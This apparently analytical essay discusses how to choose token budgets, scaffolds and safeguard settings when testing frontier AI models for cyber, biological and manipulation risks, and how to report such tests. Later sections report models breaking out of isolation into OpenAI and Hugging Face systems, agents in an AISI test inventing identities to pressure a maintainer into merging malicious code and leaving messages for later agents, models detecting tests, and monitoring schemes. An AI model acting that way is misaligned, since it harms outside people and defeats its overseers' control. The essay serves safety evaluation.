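Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. If the true rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time. An attacker who can rely on a single run doesn't need the retries that many other results depend on.

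A limit of 24 hours or $200 per run would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, and AISI might have reported that the range withstood most attacks. The same limits would have let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run still used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million that AISI allows per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks. At the median price, its twelve runs cost about $2,000 in total, which must be little compared with five months of expert labor.

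The target was configured too, with weaker defenses than a well-run company would have. Zorz lists AISI's caveats. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside.

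These caveats all mean the models look better than they would against a real hardened network. But the results may also understate what the models can do, since AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. Nobody knows which error is larger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Zero Energy fits that description quite well, apart from the skipped first step.

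AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, only days before its release. A window this short limits how long a model can run. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median would take nearly half of it, so a tester has to run its attempts in parallel and has little chance to fix a scaffold and try again. Epoch AI's longest MirrorCode run took 19 days and would not have fit.

### Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download

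When a model's weights are public, no company controls access to it. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center within the standards agency NIST, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The agencies gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, at The Last Ones, AISI's older and more weakly defended range. NIST reports that the model completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 isn't really halfway.

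Kimi K3 is far behind on average, but if its true success rate is 10%, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one complete attack. With only one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The agencies could have narrowed this range by running more attempts, and the expense would have been well justified because attackers can retry in private.

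Price is not much of a barrier either. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges costs AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Kimi K3 cost as much as GLM-5.2, 20 attempts would cost about $920.

AISI has also said that its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because it did no special tuning for them. The gap may be small with the scaffold AISI used, but it is less likely to be small if someone retrains the model. A criminal group, for example, could fine-tune Kimi K3 on thousands of successful intrusions and keep the result to itself.

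## Which setting matters for which threat?

No single test configuration can represent both a criminal group that retrains a downloaded model and a novice with a chat subscription. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (Google DeepMind and GovAI) suggest that developers base the standard for elicitation on the threat model and ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?"

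To answer that question, a tester has to know what the actor can add to the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues call these additions non-model gains, because they don't depend on a better base model, and describe three main types:

- Inference gain comes from letting the model use more computation while it works.
- Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from things that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, special hardware or government expertise.

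Attackers can combine these gains. A scaffold may improve how a hacking agent looks for flaws, while extra inference compute lets it search more code and try more exploits. Anyone with money can buy inference gain. Systems gain also takes skill, at least until somebody publishes the scaffold, and asset gain is mostly limited to states.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans, Altman and colleagues consider the objection that these gains don't change the risk much, because the base model limits what a scaffold or a bigger budget can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the objection is right, testers should focus on each new model and worry less about who will use it.

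They reply that abilities below the frontier keep reaching more people, so more actors can cause serious harm even if the most dangerous abilities stay at the frontier. They want developers to keep testing models, but expect controls on the model alone to become less effective.

Both the base model and the scaffold can affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the base model clearly mattered there. But an outside scaffold raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to about 95%. The scaffold's effect is more useful for choosing a test configuration, because many thresholds concern a particular actor. An old model can cross a threshold for novices when somebody publishes a better scaffold, even if frontier models haven't improved.

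### What $20, $1,000 and $100,000 buy

AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most, figures that help estimate how many attempts an actor could afford. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns and paid under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few.

Suppose an attacker's budget buys *n* independent attempts at one target. The attacker has even odds of at least one success if the success rate per attempt is:

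p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate needs log 20 / log 2, or about 4.3, times as many attempts as the attacker. At $10 per attempt, this gives:

| Attacker's budget | Attempts at $10 | Attempts at $60 | Success rate that gives even odds, at $10 | What the tester must spend on that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2 | 0 | 29% | $90 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 16 | 0.7% | about $4,300 |
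| $100,000 | 10,000 | 1,666 | 0.007% | about $432,000 |

An attacker with $20 needs a model that is good at the task, and nine test runs would probably reveal that. An attacker with $1,000 can use a model that succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts. A tester who runs that task ten times has a 93% chance of seeing only failures. Nobody will spend $432,000 on each task to rule out success by an attacker with $100,000, so a tester has to find a setup that succeeds more often. Larger budgets also help less than the table indicates when attempts fail for the same reason.

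Harder targets cost more per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $20 would not pay for one run, $1,000 would pay for five and $100,000 would pay for about 595. But Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so an attacker facing that network would need only one.

### The HAWK attack

The attacker with $100,000 could also spend it all on one hard problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a project of this size that targeted HAWK, an experimental digital signature system meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

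HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. One Anthropic researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, with model use that cost roughly $100,000 at API prices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

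Several agents worked on the problem together, using mathematical software and published papers, rather than making 10,000 separate attempts. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A tester who stopped at $60, the upper limit of AISI's run costs, would have ended the project after 0.06% of the spending.

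The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. So someone with a good technical education, $100,000 and the same model could plausibly do similar work. But $100,000 is the cost of a project that succeeded. An attacker doesn't know beforehand which systems have a flaw, so the expected cost of breaking one includes the projects that find nothing.

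Anthropic spent about as much on a second project, which produced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first responded that no improvement was possible, and a tester following a fixed script would have recorded a failure. It found the improvement after a few short messages told it to keep looking for something new.

The HAWK attack is easier to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish, so anyone can see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack requires far too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attacker without such researchers would have spent $100,000 without knowing whether the attack was correct.

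### A novice with a public product

OpenAI's biology threshold describes a novice with only a basic technical background. This person may have a few hundred dollars for subscriptions and several months to spare, but can check the model's answers only by running the experiment. Account bans and DNA screening also make the risk of detection high.

The most relevant test therefore uses the released product with its safeguards on. The tester should include the most capable mode a subscriber can buy and try to get around the refusals, as a determined novice will. The tester should grade only the answer the novice would act on. Volunteers with the same background can show whether the help is enough in practice.

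A developer also has to choose what to compare a model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Under both rules, a model can cross the threshold even if it helps a novice no more than a rival's existing chatbot does. Google DeepMind may still consider rival products when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

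It is useful to test the helpful-only variant first. If even that variant gives volunteers little help, the developer doesn't need to rely much on its biological safeguards. If it helps them a lot, the public's safety depends on those safeguards, and the developer should put most of its effort into attacking them.

Theft of model weights matters less for biological weapons. Google DeepMind thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with these weapons, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This supports testing with safeguards on, as long as nobody else steals the weights and publishes them.

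### A criminal group attacking networks

A criminal group may have between $1,000 and $100,000, a few good programmers and several weeks. It can reliably check whether an exploit works by running it, and it faces little risk of detection until it enters a live network.

One test should therefore measure how well the model can find and exploit flaws when it has no safeguards, a good scaffold, tens of millions of tokens per run and many attempts. For the live intrusion, the success rate on a single attempt is more informative. OpenAI's middle tier for cyber risk includes removing a bottleneck that keeps "small organizations" from scaling up their attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. To judge whether a model has reached that tier, a tester should look at cost per success as well as the hardest target the model can break.

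A second test should measure how much of this ability the group can get from the deployed product if it can open new accounts, disguise its requests and use published jailbreaks. Attackers can get past a commercial tool's refusals, as they did in the Claude Code espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

Even if the safeguards work perfectly, the group may switch to another model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues warn that attackers can avoid the need for a jailbreak by using an open-weight model with more inference compute. A strong result on the second test therefore shows only that this product won't help the criminals much.

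### A state with stolen weights

A state that has stolen a model can spend almost without limit, employ experts and work for years. It can check results on private copies of its targets or in its own laboratories. Since the model runs on the state's computers, the developer can't see how it is being used.

Some attackers, such as states, have material that testers lack. Only a maximum-resource test, with fine-tuning and no safeguards, comes close to measuring how much a model would help them, and even that test will miss the extra help the model gives because they have this material. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a private tester cannot find out how much a model would help a state that has the classified material.

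Secret data from the developer's own government can fill only part of this gap. But asset gain concerns only the few actors that hold such assets. A developer doesn't need to assume that a criminal group has a secret collection of software flaws just because a state might.

These tests mainly help decide how well a developer should guard the weights. Google DeepMind, whose security levels are in line with those of the RAND Corporation, recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that reach its critical levels in biology, cyber or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could replace any of the company's AI research teams. It accepts that states might want a model with strong cyber abilities, but expects that defenders could adapt. By this ranking, tests of AI research ability matter most for theft by a state,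 because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to build a much stronger one.

### Anyone with downloaded weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the possible users range from hobbyists to states, and they can keep working on the model for as long as they like. A verifier is available for only some tasks. Users face little risk of detection while the model runs on their own hardware.

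If they rent hardware, the cloud company could in theory look for unusual amounts of computation, but Goemans, Altman and colleagues aren't sure that misuse would require enough to stand out. Judging by prices, it often wouldn't, since 20 attempts by Kimi K3 at AISI's simulated network would cost only about $920 at GLM-5.2's price.

The deployed configuration has little meaning for a downloadable model, because an attacker can bypass any filtered version the developer hosts by downloading the unfiltered one. A tester should use the maximum-resource configuration, fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and leave a wide margin for better methods that appear later.

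Large token budgets matter especially for open models, because users can make up for a weaker model by using more tokens. Goemans, Altman and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. With another inference technique, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for an ordinary computer, performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. A comparison at equal token budgets would not have shown either result.

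For the same reason, the developer should keep watching what users do with the model after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest monitoring benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new methods. The developer can use what it finds to warn defenders and to help decide whether to publish the next model.

### A developer automating its own AI research

In most of these cases, someone outside the company may try much harder than the testers did. AI research is different because the most capable user is probably the developer. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence alongside ordinary tests.

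The reasoning is sound but limited. Google DeepMind's researchers have strong commercial reasons to build good scaffolds, spend a lot on inference and give the model the company's best tools. They can test many of the model's ideas by training another model and measuring the result, and they can work openly. If they can't get the model to speed up their research, an outsider with fewer computers and less experience probably can't either.

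The deployed and maximum-resource configurations are therefore almost the same for this threat. The relevant setting is the developer's everyday research setup, with its internal tools and large computing budget. OpenAI's five-hour test of Astra on one graphics processor was far more limited than this. Google DeepMind also expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so a test of the model alone could miss most of the effect.

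One of Google DeepMind's thresholds requires evidence of actual use. A model crosses it if somebody has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than the historical rate. This avoids arguments about whether a benchmark resembles real research, but the company can confirm the danger only after it has begun. The framework's alert thresholds should give earlier warning, and Google DeepMind still needs tests for those.

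Evidence from internal use can also mislead. Researchers may be slow to change how they work, so a model might be able to speed up their research even if it hasn't yet. Progress might also speed up because the company bought more computers or hired more people. The assumption that nobody will try harder is weaker if the company has strong competitors or a state might steal its model's weights. The evidence can also be limited, as in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which METR criticized.

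### A model misbehaving by itself

All the cases so far involve people who want the model's help. A model might also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by getting around a restriction to finish a task. It would have only the money, tools and permissions its deployment gives it, and would rely on its own skill. A session may last minutes or days, but thousands can run at once. Feedback from tools can act as a verifier, and the risk of detection depends on how closely people or other software watch the model.

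To assess this threat, a developer needs both capability tests and tendency tests. Tendency tests measure how often the model does something when nobody is trying to make it happen.

Google DeepMind's framework uses both. The first step is to assess whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company may still accept the risk from a model that reaches this level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. A tester should use maximum resources to measure the ability, since a weak scaffold could hide the model's skill at evading a monitor.

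The tendency test needs conditions close to deployment, because any change to the configuration can change how often the behavior occurs. If a model breaks into a server after a tester tells it to win by any means and gives it an administrator's password, the tester learns that it can do so, but learns little about how often it would do so while fixing a customer's website. The helpful-only variant is also unsuitable, because the developer has trained it to behave differently from the released model. A tester should use the released variant with its usual instructions, tools, permissions and tasks.

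Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This doesn't prove that Astra changed its behavior, but it makes good behavior in an artificial test less reassuring. To get closer to real conditions, OpenAI tested Astra in realistic work environments and simulated deployment on its own Codex traffic.

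Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a product with a million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases daily. The developer therefore also has to monitor the model after release.

### Harm before release

During training, a new model may run code and use tools inside the developer's own network, often before anyone has added the safeguards for the public version. Pre-release tests can come too late to detect risks from this internal use.

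Testing with maximum resources is the most informative way to measure a model's cyber ability, but it can also be the most dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests that the company ran with reduced safeguards so that its models could show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Without being told to target it, they also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

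OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. At the time of the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to check the model's behavior. It had also started to require stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model.

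OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a $100,000 test would need about $20,000 of extra computation.

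For a developer with a model of this strength, capability tests have to start during training, and each test needs its own containment. Tendency tests have to cover the research environment as well as the product, since the model may have very different permissions there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, similarly distinguishes three stages: research, where the company contains models in isolated environments; internal deployment, where it tests their alignment and monitors their behavior closely; and external deployment, where misuse by the public becomes a concern. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

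### Mass manipulation

OpenAI thinks tests before release should not be the main tool against influence operations. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it says many of these risks are best addressed through measures such as monitoring after deployment, and it calls its whole approach to manipulation exploratory. Goldman and Kahn (2025) had already reported, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

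There is a good argument for OpenAI's view. At Astra's output price, writing a million messages of 300 tokens each would cost only $15,000. Getting real people to see and believe them is harder and depends on accounts, platforms and the audience, so a test of the model alone leaves out much of the threat. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can predict what they call diffusion effects, which arise when many people use AI at once, by testing one model.

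A campaign also has a poor verifier, because its organizers can count clicks or commission polls but can't easily tell whether a message changed anyone's vote. They may have weeks or months and a large budget, and they are more skilled in marketing than in AI. If the developer or a social media platform detects them, they can open new accounts and continue.

However, OpenAI can monitor only its own service, so it can't see a campaign that runs on an open-weight model. The argument for monitoring also applies less well to persuasion within a single conversation. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior over their interactions with it. Researchers can measure this before release by having volunteers talk to the model and comparing them with a control group. They should use a helpful-only variant,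 since refusals would hide the ability. It makes sense to test persuasive ability in a trial with volunteers and to monitor the deployed product for organized campaigns.

### The settings side by side

The entries for money and time in this table are rough judgments, and a tester with better information about an actor should replace them.

| Threat | Money | Skill | Time | Verifier | Risk of detection | Setting to test |
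|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice seeking biological help from a public product | Up to a few hundred dollars | Basic | Months | Only the experiment itself | High, through account bans and DNA screening | Best mode on public sale, safeguards on and under attack, one final answer |
| Criminal group running cyberattacks | $1,000 to $100,000 | Good programmers | Weeks | Running the exploit | Low in preparation, higher in a live network | No safeguards, strong scaffold, long runs and many attempts, single-attempt rate for live intrusions; separate attacks on the deployed safeguards |
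| State with stolen weights and secret data | Almost unlimited | Expert | Years | Private test networks and laboratories | Very low | Maximum resources with fine-tuning, government data where possible, and a wide margin |
| Anyone using open weights | From almost nothing to a state's budget | Any level | No limit | Depends on the task | Low on private hardware | Maximum resources with fine-tuning before release, and a wide margin for later methods |
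| Developer automating its own AI research | The company's research budget | Leading researchers | Continuous | Training experiments | None, since the company approves the work | The everyday research setup, plus measured changes in the speed of research |
| Model misbehaving by itself | Whatever its deployment provides | The model's own | Minutes to days, in many sessions | Feedback from its tools | Depends on monitoring | Maximum resources for ability, deployment conditions for tendency, both starting during training |
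| Mass manipulation | Thousands of dollars or more | Marketing | Weeks to months | Noisy signs such as clicks and polls | Moderate, with replaceable accounts | Volunteer trials without refusals, plus monitoring of the deployed product |

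## How should results be reported when the maximum cannot be tested?

Several of these threats warrant testing with maximum resources, but no tester can supply the maximum. Money for tokens and time before release are limited, and somebody will later build a better scaffold than any available today.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two Astra models it tested on its Zero Energy range. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 4.7 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a run lasting all four days would have used only about 460 million tokens. More money would have paid for more runs at once, but it could not have extended a run past four days.

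The curve may peak at a much larger token budget. AISI's example model solves 30% of tasks with 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. If gains continued at that rate, the model would need 13 more doublings to solve every task, or about 400 billion tokens per run. Each run would cost about $80,000 at AISI's average price in March and take almost ten years at GPT-6.2 Astra's speed.

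### Report a curve instead of a score

AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend publishing capability curves. Testers who have run a model at the largest budget can draw the whole curve from those runs at no extra cost, so they have little excuse for publishing only the final score.

Suppose models A and B both solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 10 million tokens. B solved only 34% with 5 million, so it is gaining about 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that continues, it will pass 50% at about 32 million. A had already reached 40% at 5 million tokens and may never pass 50%. Reporting only the scores at 10 million tokens would make the two models look equally safe.

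McFadyen and colleagues also point out that both ends of the curve matter. The expensive end indicates what a well-resourced group could achieve, and the cheap end indicates how easily someone with little money could misuse the model.

However, a curve covers only one part of the configuration. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-6 Astra's results with ARC Prize's standard scaffold how much better the model would do with memory features. A curve can also flatten because the tester set a time limit or a cap on turns, so readers need to know those limits too.

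### Find the minimum informative budget

In July 2026, AISI was working to define "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators would raise the token budget until the share of tasks the model can solve at all stops growing. Failures at that budget would be better evidence that the model can't do the remaining tasks.

It is hard to tell when reach has stopped growing, because doubling the budget can add nothing by chance. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. On a suite of 71 tasks, that is about six tasks, or 2.5 per doubling. If new successes arrive at random at that rate, about 8% of doublings will add none. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, where a tenfold budget gained less than one and a half problems, about two doublings in three would add none. A tester who stopped at the first doubling that added nothing would usually stop too early.

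The definition of reach can also exclude dangerous tasks, because McFadyen and colleagues count only tasks that a model solves at least twice. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task per attempt has an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, but an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so the attack would be outside its reach by this definition.

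The right budget also changes between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores stopped rising early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving, so a budget that was informative last year may be too small for this year's model. AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher on its hacking tasks with 100 million tokens or more, whereas 16,000 tokens were enough for medical conversations. Testers can therefore find a minimum informative budget for medical advice, but not yet for hacking, where they need it more.

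### Forecast expensive runs from cheap ones

If testing at the informative budget is too expensive, a tester can try to predict the result. AISI lists how to do this as an open question and says it is developing methods. Goemans, Altman and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in forecasting, but think it is currently difficult to base a safety decision on a forecast. They are most hopeful about predicting the effect of extra inference compute, because it seems to follow regular scaling laws. The effect of a new scaffold is harder to extrapolate, and it is difficult even to establish a baseline for secret government data.

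AISI's published time horizons are enough to try out a simple forecast and check its error:

1. Take a model that AISI has estimated at both budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, a factor of 6.
2. Take the horizon of the strongest current models at the small budget, which is about 2 hours.
3. Multiply by 6 to forecast their horizon at the large budget, which gives 12 hours.
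4. Compare the forecast with AISI's estimate at 50 million tokens, which is about 14 hours.

The forecast is 2 hours too low, an error of 14%. That is impressive for a method that tests the new model with only a twentieth of the tokens. But this is a single comparison between rounded figures, and the 14 hours is uncertain because AISI's suite has few long tasks. The underestimate is also worrying, because a factor taken from an older model will tend to be too low if newer models gain more from extra tokens.

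A similar forecast for software was far too high. The 25% gain that AISI reported between 1 million and 10 million tokens is probably about 13 percentage points. If every tenfold increase added that much, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, as McFadyen and colleagues did, would have added 3.5 points. It added 0.3. The comparison is rough because the 13 points are an average over two benchmarks, but even half that rate would have predicted a gain several times too large.

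Forecasts over repeated attempts can have larger errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, the formula that assumes independent attempts overestimates the four-attempt score by about 27 points.

The errors go in both directions, so a tester can't fix them with a standard correction. A forecast still helps the tester decide which tasks are worth an expensive run. If the tester publishes the forecast before those runs, readers can also see how well the method works.

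### How large should a safety margin be?

A developer can also lower its alarm level to allow for what the test missed. The simplest way is to subtract a measured gap from the danger threshold. The table shows the results for a 50% threshold, using gaps from earlier tests.

| What the weaker test lacked | Measured gap in points | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly twice the tokens, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 49.7% |
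| Ten times the tokens, FrontierMath | 11.7 | 38.3% |
| Memory features, GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 35.9 | 14.1% |
| The best outside scaffold instead of OpenAI's, GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 57.1 | Below zero |

The FrontierMath gap has an uncertainty of 11.0 points, so a cautious developer would use a margin of about 23 points and set the alarm level at 27%, which is strict but workable. A margin for scaffolds is unworkable because it would put the alarm level below zero, and every model would then need extra protections, even one that solved nothing. It would make more sense for the developer to spend more on the scaffold or to stop arguing that the model lacks the capability.

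For long tasks, a margin works better as a multiple. Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours, and attackers can use ten times as many tokens as the tester. With the exponent of 0.65 from AISI's horizons, ten times the tokens multiplies the horizon by about 4.5, so the alarm should go off when the tester measures a horizon of 1.8 hours. Exponents between 0.54 and 0.83 are also plausible, which puts the alarm between 1.2 and 2.3 hours.

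Some of the enhancements that Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than twentyfold would, so a single one could have exceeded the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first scaling policy.

### Test again after release

A margin only has to cover the period until the next test, so regular testing allows a smaller margin. In 2024, AISI suggested testing models throughout their life cycle, including after significant changes such as new tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues propose reassessing a released model whenever someone finds a new way to elicit more capability from it. Most company frameworks instead base reassessment on a fixed interval or a new model version.

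If the published curve extends far enough, anyone can use it to look up what the same money buys after token prices fall, without new runs. If prices halve every year, then with the same exponent of 0.65, the horizon an attacker can afford on a fixed budget grows by about 57% a year, even though the model hasn't changed. New models improve much faster than that, but for a model with public weights this growth continues as long as prices keep falling.

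A new scaffold does require new runs, because the old curve doesn't apply to it. To limit the cost, a tester can start with a random sample of the tasks the model failed before. If the new scaffold solves none of 30 such tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that it would solve fewer than about 10% of the rest. At $10 a run, that check costs $300. If the scaffold solves several, the developer has good reason to pay for a full assessment.

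### A reporting checklist

People need to know a test's configuration to repeat it or update its result. The table lists what a report should contain, using the invented hacking test in which the helpful-only variant solved between 40 and 75 of 100 tasks as an example, with some new details made up to complete it.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version, variant and test date | Release candidate, helpful-only, first week of October |
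| Safeguards, and how refusals count | All off; a refusal counts as a failure |
| Scaffold, tools and network | Command line, hacking tools, context compaction, no internet |
| Limits per attempt | 10 million output tokens, no time limit |
| Attempts, feedback and scoring | Five attempts, with a signal on success; 60 solved on one attempt, 75 within five |
| Results at a smaller budget | 40 and 55 at 1 million tokens, so both scores are still rising by 20 points per tenfold increase |
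| Cost | At most $250,000 in total, or $2,500 per task |
| Attacker that the test represents | Criminal group that can retry in private |
| Human help and known faults | No hints; two tasks had broken servers |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra would leave many of these rows blank for some tests, and academic papers usually report even less. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They could analyze the full text of 4,766 of these papers.

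| Detail | Share of full texts that disclose it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every applicable setting, and none of the 705 papers on education did. The overall share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026.

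These omissions make the papers hard to use as evidence about current AI, and the missing test dates make it hard to say even how outdated the research is. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

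An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the model tested. A policymaker who reads that "AI fails" at a task may not learn that the model was old and had no tools.

Small omissions can add up. If nine settings each cut a model's performance by 10% and their effects multiply, only 39% of it remains. Gringras and Salahshoor give a more extreme illustration for a coding benchmark, where nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. They estimated six of the nine effects from related comparisons, and the other three also involve a change of model, so the illustration doesn't measure the effect of settings alone.

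The audit is limited as evidence about safety testing because it covers academic papers on applied tasks, not developers' tests for dangerous abilities. It also relied on a language model to extract the details, with human coders checking a sample. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they want journals to enforce and funders to require. A checklist would let readers see that a test was weak, but someone would still have to run a better one.

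### Powerful tests can cause harm

More realistic, less restricted tests are also more dangerous to run. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what the team found.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

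In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

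AISI gives several reasons for the behavior. The task was hard, nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

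The incident also undermined the test as a measurement. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the runs lacked the independence that the usual formulas for repeated attempts assume.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, about nine weeks after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. Testers must now justify internet access each time they grant it. Live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task, and AISI checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

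Other testers had similar trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of its test environments had internet access by mistake, and that some models took offensive actions in the real world. Reuters reports that, after three incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them in August with new safeguards.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control its behavior. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. These precautions matter most in a maximum-resource test, where the tester has deliberately removed many of the safeguards.

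### What an offline test misses

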